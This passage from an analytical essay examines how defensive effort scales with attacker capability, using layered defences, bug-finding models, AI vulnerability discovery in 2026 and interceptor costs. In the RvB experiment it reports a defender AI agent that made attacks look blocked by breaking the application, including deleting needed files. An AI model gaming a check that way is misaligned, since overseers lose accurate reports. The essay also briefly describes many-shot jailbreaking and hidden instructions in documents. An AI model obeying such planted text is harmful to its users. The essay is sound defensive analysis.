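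Layers can fail together even without a common flaw, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) takes this idea from research on software reliability. Experiments in that field found that when separate teams wrote the same program, their versions' failures were strongly correlated, not independent as engineers had hoped. Models by Eckhardt and Lee, and by Hughes, show that any remaining common influence, even just receiving the same inputs, is enough to cause this correlation.

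If each layer fails 10 per cent of the time against half of all attacks and 76 per cent of the time against the other half, its average failure rate is 43 per cent. Holding the risk at 0.1 per cent then takes 29 layers against 5 attempts and 79 against 5 million, because nearly all the attacks that get past the first few layers are the ones that are hard to stop. If the difficulty of attacks varies smoothly all the way up to unstoppable, the required number of layers can grow faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts. When every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally common among attacks, the average chance of passing n layers is 1/(n + 1). The required number of layers is then about N/L, the number of attempts divided by the permitted risk, which is 5,000 layers for 5 attempts and grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

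So the shape of the curve depends on the hardest attacks, and a layer's average failure rate is a poor guide to those. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. If this works, the layers fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Attempts can also be correlated, which helps the defender because a layer that stops one attack then tends to stop similar ones. Lohn's 2019 paper finds that similarity among attackers reduces the required defence more than similarity among layers increases it, and presents hackers' tight communities as a reason for optimism. The 2025 paper supposes that AI will supply the originality these hackers lack. That may be too pessimistic if most attackers use the same few AI models, because their attacks could well be similar.

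### How independent are real layers?

NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, ran attacks against 37 of them in 2012 and 2013. Frei (2013), in *Correlation of Detection Failures*, compared how often pairs of products missed the same attack with the rate expected if their failures were independent, calculated by multiplying their individual failure rates. The actual rate was higher than expected in 91 per cent of 606 pairs, and in those pairs it was on average 6.1 times the expected rate. Frei attributes this to vendors drawing on the same sources of information about new threats.

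In one test, NSS Labs tried 1,711 exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw) against nine firewalls. Frei counted how many exploits would get past every firewall in a row of a given length, averaged over all possible choices of firewalls.

| Firewalls in a row | Exploits that pass all of them | Number expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 15 | 2.7 |
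| 3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 | under 0.001 |
| 9 | 8 | effectively 0 |

The second firewall removes more than three quarters of the remaining exploits, the third removes a third of what is left, and those after the fifth remove almost none. Eight exploits get past all nine firewalls. An attacker who picked exploits at random from this collection would have an even chance of getting past all nine within about 150 attempts.

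It is uncertain how far this floor applies elsewhere. In NSS Labs' other three tests, no exploit got past every product, although two got past 12 of 13 antivirus products. All the exploits were publicly known, so the vendors could have closed these gaps by updating their products. But NSS Labs used no zero days, which firewalls would presumably miss more often.

Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, found much more independence between products. They followed malicious links in spam emails, let the attacks infect their test machines, and recorded which of more than 40 products would have detected each of 36 groups of attacks. The products overlapped only slightly more than independent ones would have. The best antivirus program missed 7 of the 36 groups and the best system for flagging dangerous websites missed 14. If these misses were independent, about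 2.7 groups would be expected to get past both. In the test, 3 did, and a spam filter caught all of them.

Part of the difference may come from what each product inspected. Frei compared firewalls with each other and with other devices that read the same network traffic, while the antivirus program, the website checker and the spam filter each looked at a different trace of the attack. But a sample of 36 groups is too small to reveal a shared flaw that affects one attack in a thousand, and the criminals behind these mass attacks had not tailored them to any particular defence.

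Recent work on AI also suggests that added layers often protect less than they would if they failed independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two AI models acting as judges were worth little more than one independent layer, whereas one judge and a set of fixed rules were worth about two. The test did not include an attacker searching for actions that both filters would miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which different AI models wrote versions of the same programs. Combining five versions by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, which is a problem for defenders who plan to use AI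 to add layers cheaply. For networks that run varied software, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) finds that assuming flaws are independent leads to overestimates of the effort an attacker needs, and that variety helps less when the software is of poor quality.

The first few layers of different kinds therefore probably work roughly as Lohn's formula predicts, but there is much less reason to expect the twentieth to do so. A company can combine a firewall, passwords, antivirus software and human monitoring, but it would struggle to name 27 kinds of protection that share no supplier, administrator or blind spot.

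### Fixed and running costs

Even when layers are perfectly independent, their number doesn't fully measure the burden of defence, because they also affect the people the system is meant to serve. Lohn mentions that layers slow down digital processes, annoy users and add expense. If each layer independently and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate actions, ten layers block about 10 per cent of them, 27 block 24 per cent and 80 block 55 per cent. Correlation would help here, because layers that make the same mistakes annoy fewer people. AI might also help, since Lohn suggests that defenders could make their layers more sensitive if AI made false alarms easier to investigate.

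Running costs may change the exponent. Buying and maintaining a layer costs about the same whether it faces ten attacks or ten million, but inspection costs rise with the number of attempts. If a layer costs $100,000 a year and each inspection costs one cent, ten million inspections cost as much as the layer itself. When the layers work in sequence and each attempt goes no further than the first layer that stops it, an attempt faces only 1.75 layers on average when p is 0.43. Inspection costs much more if all the layers check every attempt in parallel. The survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) identifies extra computing as the main drawback of running several malware detectors in parallel, and AI filters also use computation on every request they check.

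| Attempts a year | Layers | Fixed cost | Inspection, layers in a row | Inspection, all layers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $1.0m | under $1 | under $1 |
| 5 million | 27 | $2.7m | $0.09m | $1.4m |
| 5 billion | 35 | $3.5m | $88m | $1.8bn |

The fixed cost grows logarithmically throughout. The cost of inspection grows in proportion to attempts if the layers work in a row, and slightly faster if they all inspect at once, because the number of layers inspecting each attempt also rises. With layers in a row, inspection is a trivial part of the budget at 5 million attempts, and ε for total spending is close to zero. At 5 billion attempts, inspection makes up nearly all of the budget and ε is close to 1.

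Many defenders are far from that point because they have to inspect legitimate traffic anyway. If a company handles a billion legitimate requests and 5 million attacks a year, a tenfold increase in attacks would raise its inspection load by less than 5 per cent. Inspection costs that grow in proportion to attacks can also be affordable when an attempt costs the attacker far more than it costs the defender to check, although cheaper AI may cut attackers' costs faster than defenders'.

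Inspection also gives defenders information about attackers. In the companion paper on AI and the cyber offence-defence balance, Lohn points out that attackers who make more attempts run a greater risk of discovery, and that defenders can use those discoveries to trace attacks to their source and disrupt the equipment used to carry them out. Doing so reduces the number of future attempts, an effect that none of the formulas above include.

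## Finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers use them

Adding layers does not fix the flaws in each layer. A defender can also find and repair those flaws, but has to do so before an attacker finds and uses them. For both sides, each new flaw usually takes longer to find than the last, and the size of this increase has a large effect on ε.

### One attacker against a million bugs

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, which has a million bugs. Each bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year, enough to find one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments,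 which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

Anderson writes that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs, and that there is a 10 per cent chance Paddy's bug is among them. The testing hours Anderson states give 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance, which strengthens the point. Although Brian tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy, he has almost certainly not found Paddy's bug.

If Paddy tests for A hours and Brian for D hours, the expected number of bugs that Paddy knows and Brian doesn't is about

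S = N × (A/M) × e^(−D/M)

where N is the number of bugs and M is the average time needed to find a given one. (This assumes that A is much smaller than M.) Holding S fixed gives D = M × ln(NA/MS), and ε is M/D. Brian's 10 million hours are a hundredth of M, so his ε is 100. If Paddy worked 1 per cent longer, Brian would have to double his testing to compensate, and if Paddy recruited one equally busy friend, Brian would need 70 times as much.

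ε falls to 1 when Brian reaches a billion hours, and keeps falling after that. This is the same pattern as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, with defence measured in hours instead of flaws found. Each tenfold rise in Paddy's effort then adds 2.3 billion hours to what Brian needs. So Anderson's example, which looks like a hopeless case for defenders, has logarithmic growth at its far end. The trouble is the cost of getting there. Keeping Paddy to an average of 0.1 usable bugs takes 2.3 billion hours, or more than a million people testing full time for a year.

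Anderson considers three ways the defender's problem might be easier. Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy needs only a hundred volunteers. A single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software) prevents a common type of error. Or designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find all its bugs, though Anderson doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience. The first two reduce N, and in the formula a hundredfold cut in N exactly offsets a hundredfold rise in A. These reductions are valuable, but an attacker whose effort keeps growing will eventually offset them.

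### Bugs of unequal difficulty

Some bugs in real software are harder to find than others. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball tried to explain why the failure rate in the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems fell only as k/t, where t is the amount of testing and k is a constant. If all bugs were equally hard to find, the rate would have fallen exponentially as testers found and fixed them. With this k/t decline, a team that wants software to run for 10,000 hours between failures must test it for at least 10,000 hours.

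The proposed explanation is that some bugs show up far more often than others. Testing removes the common ones quickly and leaves many rare ones. The k/t pattern arises when each tenfold range of rarity contains about the same number of bugs. For example, about as many bugs would appear once in 10,000 to 100,000 tests as once in 1,000 to 10,000.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found a similar pattern in a popular kind of automated testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and records which ones make it crash. Using two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, they found that the number of additional bugs grew only linearly as the number of machines grew exponentially. Finding each further bug in the same time might take twice as many machines, whereas twice as many machines found the same bugs again in half the time. The returns were even worse for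 some programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, where 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did.

Böhme and Falk simulated these larger fleets by compressing the time stamps in records from ordinary runs, assuming that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead. In a small follow-up test, fuzzers that did not share their discoveries scaled much worse.

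It would be easy to conclude from the exponential cost of new bugs that defence must grow exponentially too. But the attacker faces the same cost. If bugs are spread evenly across bands of rarity, and the two sides test independently, the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

S = k × ln(1 + A/D)

This depends only on the ratio of A to D, so ε is 1. For example, if each doubling of testing reveals one more bug, a defender who tests as much as the attacker leaves the attacker with one usable bug on average. To reduce that to 0.1, the defender must test about 14 times as much as the attacker, however much the attacker tests.

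| Attacker's testing (hours) | Defender's testing, bugs equally hard (Anderson's example) | Defender's testing, bugs spread evenly across bands of rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 billion | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 billion | 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 billion | 1.4 million |
| 1 million | 9.2 billion | 14 million |

In both columns, the attacker is limited to an average of 0.1 usable bugs. The columns describe different programs, so the large gap in level means little, but the slopes differ because of how much the bugs vary in difficulty. A defender who tests for long enough finds nearly all the bugs if they are equally hard to find, but if their difficulty varies widely, there are always rarer bugs that only the attacker may happen to find.

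Böhme and Falk illustrate their result with a hypothetical case in which Google runs a hundred times its usual number of machines for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker would then need a hundred times that many machines to find five more. They estimate that an attacker with only twice Google's new total would have at most a 15 per cent chance of finding even one. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which makes the chance of finding at least one roughly even.

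Better search methods can also find more bugs without adding machines. Security researchers who responded to the paper pointed out that a better fuzzer can reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. If a new method speeds up the search for every bug equally and both sides have it, A/D stays the same and so does the risk. If it finds bugs that older methods never could, no amount of testing with the older methods will protect against it.

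AI models may be improving in this second way. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, models went from finding under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each more capable model exposes bugs that were previously out of reach, and that the total is finite but nobody is close to finding them all. AISLE's business is finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the fuzzing results fit this view.

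### Repairing everything

A defender might instead aim to repair every weakness, after which extra attack effort would achieve nothing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates how long this takes when testing and repair alternate in rounds. The system starts with N weaknesses, and each one still open has a probability of at least ρ of being found in each round. The defender repairs whatever it finds by the next round, and no later change undoes a repair.

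A given weakness then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ρ)^t. The chance that at least one of the N survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N × (1 − ρ)^t and therefore below N × e^(−ρt). Setting this equal to a small number δ shows that the defender has repaired everything, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

t = ln(N/δ)/ρ

rounds, rounded up. The proof does not require the rounds to be independent, so testers can change their methods as they learn.

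If ρ stays fixed, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of weaknesses, which favours defenders. With ρ at 5 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, 1,000 weaknesses take 231 rounds and a million take 369. But to keep ρ at 5 per cent for a million weaknesses, each round must find about a thousand times as many as it would for 1,000. If each round instead picks one of the N weaknesses at random, ρ is 1/N and the number of rounds becomes N × ln(N/δ).

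| Weaknesses | Rounds if ρ is 5% | Rounds if each picks one weakness at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 185 | 920 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 11,500 |
| 10,000 | 277 | 138,000 |
| 1 million | 369 | 18 million |

In most of the rounds in the last column, testing picks a weakness that the defender has already repaired. With 1,000 weaknesses, the first half take about 700 rounds to find, while the last one takes 1,000 on average. Required testing grows slightly faster than the number of weaknesses, N, and its elasticity with respect to N is about 1.1 when N is 1,000. N depends on attack capability only if better attackers can use weaknesses that others can't.

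Defenders finish much sooner when each repair closes a whole family of weaknesses. If the 1,000 weaknesses fall into ten equal families, the average time to finish drops from about 7,500 rounds to 29. The same arithmetic explains the benefit of Anderson's new compiler. If half of the repairs fail, the time limit only roughly doubles, provided the failed ones do not reopen any weaknesses.

Majumdar and Chavan stress that real systems may not meet their conditions. A report of a weakness can be wrong, and an update that fixes one problem can bring back an older one. For example, further training can weaken safety behaviour that a language model has already learned. They recommend keeping every past attack as a test that each new version must pass, along with harmless requests that it must not block, since a filter could otherwise pass by blocking everything.

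### Attack surfaces that keep growing

The theorem also requires N to be finite and fixed, which fits poorly with an AI system whose makers keep extending it. As language models accept longer inputs, they become open to attacks that would not have fitted before. One such attack, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the input with examples of a model obeying harmful requests until the target model does the same. New tools and permissions create more openings for attack.

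For an attack surface that grows without limit, Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result. If every attack has some lasting chance of discovery once it becomes possible, the defender will eventually cover each one, but may never have covered all of them at any one time. In their simplest example, the defender covers one attack per round from an endless list, so each attack eventually stops working but there are always others that still work.

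If new weaknesses appear at a steady rate, the number of open ones levels off. If each update cycle adds five and the defender has a 5 per cent chance per cycle of finding and repairing each open weakness, that number settles at about 100. Halving it requires either doubling the chance of repair or halving the number of new weaknesses. Repairing every weakness eventually does little to hinder a persistent attacker, who can use whichever ones are open at the time.

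Some weaknesses cannot be removed because they come from something the system has to do. An AI assistant that reads documents for its user has to read some from strangers, and any of these could contain hidden instructions. Similarly, an office needs a door, and a bank needs staff who answer the phone. Defenders can only monitor such weaknesses, which takes attention for as long as they exist.

Who gains from better searching depends on whether defenders can repair the weaknesses they find. Suppose a building has 100 entrances and 20 guards, each able to watch one entrance. If burglars and guards each find ten entrances at random, the guards can watch all ten of theirs, which leaves the burglars about nine they can use. If better methods reveal all 100 entrances to both sides, the guards can still watch only 20, so the burglars can use 80. If the guards could instead brick up every entrance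 they found, the same improvement would leave the burglars with none. Guards also have to be paid every year, while a brick wall costs little once it is built.

### What AI found in 2026

Software companies can fix most of the vulnerabilities in their products, and in 2026 AI models found many for them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

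In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for vulnerabilities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the project found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in its first month. Much of this work took place inside companies that publish little about their repairs, but Anthropic keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities it discloses to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

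| Date | Disclosed | Projects | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

The share patched doubled, but the number of disclosed vulnerabilities not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 vulnerabilities a day, and the affected projects patched about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic disclosed nothing more. The share was low in May partly because Anthropic's project was only six weeks old, but that explanation is weaker for November.

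Most of the growth came from searching more projects. The number of projects rose 2.4-fold, while disclosures per project rose only from 5.7 to 7.5. If discoveries in any one program grow with the logarithm of search effort, the repair work for its maintainers (the people who look after it, often as volunteers) should grow slowly while the tools stay the same. A better model could still increase that work suddenly.

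Critics count far fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, and calculates that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains much of the difference. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the 629 include every finding for which maintainers released a patch after the report, whether or not they replied to it. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no person has checked, so maintainers can hardly be faulted for not fixing them. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model.

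### Checking, patching and installing

A flaw goes through several steps between discovery and repair, and in 2026 backlogs formed at the steps that people carry out. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000. It described human checking as its bottleneck. It then began sending unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. In *OSS Scanner*, the page describing this service, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle.

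The quality of the reports matters as much as their number. Outside security firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they had reviewed to be valid, but that figure includes duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves work but reveals the flaws to attackers and maintainers at the same time.

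Better checking may speed up repair. Cornelißen's own much smaller project checked each finding and supplied reproducible evidence before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. The sample covers only 15 projects, which may have been easier cases, but the contrast with 12 per cent suggests that some of the delay comes from sorting through reports rather than writing patches.

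In late 2026, people could not check and fix weaknesses in open-source software as quickly as they were being found, so more searching would mostly have added to the backlog. Large companies may not have this problem because they can assign their own engineers to the work, and the situation could change quickly if AI takes over the checking.

A long queue is dangerous only if attackers find the same flaws before the patches arrive. The two models of difficulty predict very different amounts of overlap between what attackers and defenders find. In Anderson's example, there is a 1 per cent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. If difficulty varies widely and each doubling of testing reveals one more bug, a defender who tests as much as an attacker with 20 bugs will already have found about 19 of them. The rate at which two searchers find the same flaws would therefore be good evidence about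 ε.

The evidence on this is thin. Anthropic's ledger marks about 4.4 per cent of findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck interprets as flaws that other people found and fixed while the reports waited. But the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than a real increase. An earlier VulnCheck review found several patches that predated Anthropic's report, and mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. All of these cases involve defenders finding the same flaws as other defenders.

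VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities and knows of only two that attackers have exploited so far. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, describes an attack on file-server software through a critical flaw that lets intruders bypass the login and run their own code. The low rate of exploitation may not last, because attackers with models as good as Mythos could search the same programs and may well find the same flaws, and finding a flaw first does not protect defenders until it is patched.

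The repair delay has its own elasticity. Suppose attackers would take ten years on average to find a particular flaw, and the defender needs 90 days to repair it after discovery. The chance that attackers find it before the repair is about 2.4 per cent. If they search ten times faster, the chance rises to 22 per cent, and the defender must repair the flaw within nine days to bring it back to 2.4 per cent. The speed of repair must therefore grow in proportion to the speed of the attackers' search. But repair time can only fall so far, because users have to test and install each patch, and attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw. If this takes at least a week, faster repair can offset at most about a 13-fold rise in attack speed, and ε for repair effort grows without bound as the defender approaches that limit.

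### Can AI do the repairs?

Anthropic's researchers at first wrote patches by hand for the flaws Claude found, then hired outside help as the number of flaws grew. Anthropic says it is working to automate patching.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, tested a fully automatic version of the cycle that Majumdar and Chavan describe. They chose ten known vulnerabilities in a small pharmacy management web application. In each round, one AI agent attacked the application and wrote a report, and another used the report to change the code. The defender's success rate reached 80 per cent in the third round and 90 per cent in the fifth and final round. Meanwhile, the attacker's successful exploits rose from five to seven, so it was still finding new ways in as the defender closed the old ones.

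If 90 per cent means that nine of the ten flaws were closed, and if every flaw were equally easy to find and repair, the expected number left open would fall tenfold every five rounds. Fifteen rounds would then have a 99 per cent chance of closing all ten. This estimate is likely to be optimistic, because the last flaw is probably harder to find or repair than the others.

The experiment also shows that a blocked attack is poor evidence of a repair. Huang and colleagues compared their system with one in which the agents simply cooperated. In the cooperative system, the share of attacks that appeared to be blocked exceeded the share of genuine repairs by as much as 60 percentage points, because the defender sometimes stopped an attack by breaking the application, for example by deleting files it needed. The defender caused no such failures when it had an attacker's detailed reports. An application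 with ten known flaws is a very small test compared with an operating system. A faulty operating system patch could stop millions of computers from working, so maintainers have good reason to check AI-written patches before releasing them.

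## Protecting many targets at once

A company that repairs every flaw in one application may still run hundreds of others, and an attacker needs only one of them to be weak. Economists use the term "weakest-link" for protection in which the safety of the whole depends on its least protected part. For example, if any infected laptop on a network can reach the customer database, the network is only as safe as its least secure laptop. This does not apply to a chain of shops, where a burglar who breaks into one shop can steal only that shop's goods.

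Suppose an attacker can put all its effort into any one of 200 identical targets, and the defender can neither predict which one nor move its defences in time. The defender then has to give every target the protection it would need on its own. If one target needs 30 units of defence against 100 units of attack, and 300 units against 10,000, then 200 targets need 6,000 and 60,000 units. Having 200 targets multiplies the defence needed by 200 in both cases, so ε is still 0.5. The common complaint that defenders must protect everything while an attacker has to succeed only once explains why they need so much defence, but it doesn't show that the need rises steeply as attackers grow stronger.

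The number of targets does raise ε if it grows with attack capability. If the same hundredfold rise in attack also made ten times as many targets worth attacking, the defender would have to protect 2,000 targets at 300 units each. The total of 600,000 units is a hundred times the original 6,000, so ε is 1, with half coming from the stronger attack on each target and half from the extra targets. If an attacker can strike many targets at the same time, each one must also be safer to keep the overall risk the same.

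### The arithmetic of interceptors

Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model shows this. Suppose each interceptor hits its missile with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the defender wants to keep the chance of at least one missile getting through below 1 per cent. Against ten missiles, firing four interceptors at each would leave a 1.6 per cent chance, so the defender needs five for each, or 50 in all. Against a thousand missiles, it needs eight for each, or 8,000 in all. Stopping 100 times as many missiles therefore takes 160 times as many interceptors, an average ε of 1.1.

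If q is the chance that an interceptor misses, N the number of missiles and L the permitted risk, the defender needs about

D = N × ln(N/L) / ln(1/q)

interceptors, and ε is 1 + 1/ln(N/L). The logarithm also appears in the formula for layered barriers around one target. But a firewall can inspect millions of attempts, while an interceptor works only once, so the defender has to buy a new set for every missile. In this example ε is 1.14 at ten missiles and 1.09 at a thousand.

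If, however, the defender has time to see whether an interceptor has missed before firing another, it uses 1.25 interceptors per missile on average and needs only a modest reserve for bad luck. The last column of the table shows the stock that gives a 99 per cent chance of hitting every missile.

| Missiles | Interceptors for each, fired together | Total, fired together | Total, firing again only after a miss |
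|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | about 140 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | about 1,290 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 90,000 | about 12,600 |

The patient defender's ε is 0.93 between ten and a thousand missiles, because a large reserve evens out luck better than a small one. Defenders often have time for a second shot at a slow drone, but they have much less time with a ballistic missile.

Both totals assume that every missile is equally easy to hit. Adding more interceptors would not help against a missile that could evade all of them, just as adding more layers would not help if they all shared a flaw.

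ε also depends on the outcome the defender will accept. A defender who accepts that 4 per cent of missiles will get through needs two interceptors per missile, whatever the size of the attack, so ε is exactly 1. But the number of missiles that get through rises from less than one in an attack of ten to 40 in an attack of a thousand.

### Costs in Ukraine and the Iran war

Military analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. According to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, while a Russian Shahed attack drone costs as little as $35,000. At those prices, a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends about $85 for each dollar the attacker spent.

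Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. By its own figures, they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, about one for every four sorties. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, each kill cost only $13,000 to $21,000. About a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys. If the same share of the kills were decoys, each armed drone destroyed cost $19,000 to $32,000, still a little less than a Shahed. This comparison somewhat overstates the defence's advantage, because some of the destroyed drones were of other types and may have been cheaper.

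Cheaper interceptors make defence less expensive, but twice as many Shaheds still require about twice as many interceptors. Other parts of the defence may grow more slowly. Front-line units received over 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January. At that rate, just over four days of deliveries would supply all of February's sorties, so a shortage of interceptors probably didn't limit the number of sorties. C4ISRNET quotes the commander of one unit's drone operations saying they needed better radar. One radar can guide many interceptions, so its cost needn't rise with each extra drone until attacks overload it.

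For a time Ukraine's defences improved faster than Russia's attacks grew. CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses World Class and Improving* reports that the share of drones reaching their targets fell from almost 19 per cent in some months of autumn 2025 to 8 per cent in March 2026, despite record launches. At the March rate, Russia would have had to launch about 2.4 times as many drones to hit as many targets as before.

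Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine began to intercept a smaller share of all drones. Many of the cheap interceptors were too slow to catch the jet drones. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. By late October, some air defence units were reporting interception rates of around 80 per cent (Euronews, *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates*, 2026). Ukraine could counter more of the same drones by building more of the same interceptors, but the faster drones made much of its existing stock less useful within weeks.

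In the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the defenders could not buy more interceptors in time. *Last Rounds?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Iran launched over 2,000 drones and about 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. American forces rarely used Patriots against cheap drones, though Gulf states may have done so. But American forces did not have enough cheap interceptors, and some of the air-to-air missiles they used cost about $1 million each, 29 times as much as a Shahed drone.

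CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriots and similarly expensive systems against ballistic missiles. According to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over 800 Patriots were fired in three days (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). CSIS estimates that in the 39 days before the ceasefire, the United States used 1,060 to 1,430 of its 2,330 most advanced Patriots, at $3.9 million each (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The manufacturer makes about 600 a year, and roughly half go to other countries.

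If Patriots hit 80 per cent of the time and 500 missiles had arrived too quickly for defenders to fire again after a miss, keeping the chance of any getting through below 1 per cent would have taken 3,500 interceptors, well over the whole American stock. The defenders settled for less protection than that. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, describes interception rates as high but not perfect, with casualties and extensive damage to bases. The stock lasted partly because Iran's ballistic missile launches had fallen by 90 per cent after a week. Over a few weeks, the defence required can exceed what any amount of money can buy, even if ε is close to 1 over a decade, when factories have time to expand.

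### Nitze's test

In 1985 the American diplomat Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, turned this kind of comparison into a rule for policy. The administration was exploring defences against nuclear missiles under its Strategic Defense Initiative. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) recounts Nitze's proposal that such a system must work, survive an attack and be "cost effective at the margin". That last condition meant that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding the missiles or countermeasures needed to overcome them. Otherwise, building defences could encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

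A system passes Nitze's test if its marginal ratio R, the number of extra dollars of defence needed to cancel one extra dollar of attack, is below 1. It may pass against a small attack and fail against a large one. In the example where interceptors must be fired together, each extra missile requires about 4.9 more interceptors when there are ten missiles and 7.8 more when there are a thousand. If an interceptor costs a sixth as much as a missile, R is 0.8 at ten missiles and 1.3 at a thousand. R reaches 1 at about 58 missiles, and beyond that an attacker might profit from adding more.

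Costlow, a former Pentagon official who works on missile defence, thinks critics have given the test too much weight. It assumes that the enemy knows the true cost ratio and is willing and able to spend more on missiles. Nobody applies it to other weapons, either. The United States still builds aircraft carriers, which cost about $13 billion each, although a weapon that could sink one presumably costs far less. Costlow also argues that nobody would regret stopping ten North Korean warheads, even if the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

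Figures from Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 support this last point. *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War*, by the Washington think tank JINSA, estimates that American and Israeli interceptors cost about $1.5 billion and prevented about $15 billion of property damage. The Iranian missiles cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion, so it is unclear which side spent less, but the defence was clearly worth its cost if the damage estimate is roughly right. This is a good reason to buy interceptors even when they cost more than the missiles they stop, though the defender will still need more of them if the attacker builds more missiles.

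### Choosing what to protect

Defenders can also leave some targets unprotected. *Report Estimates US Used $1.25 Billion Worth of THAAD Interceptors* cites figures from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on Iran's missile attacks on Israel in June 2025. Of the more than 500 missiles fired, Israeli and American defences tried to intercept 258 and probably let another 272 fall in open areas, which roughly halved the number of interceptors needed.

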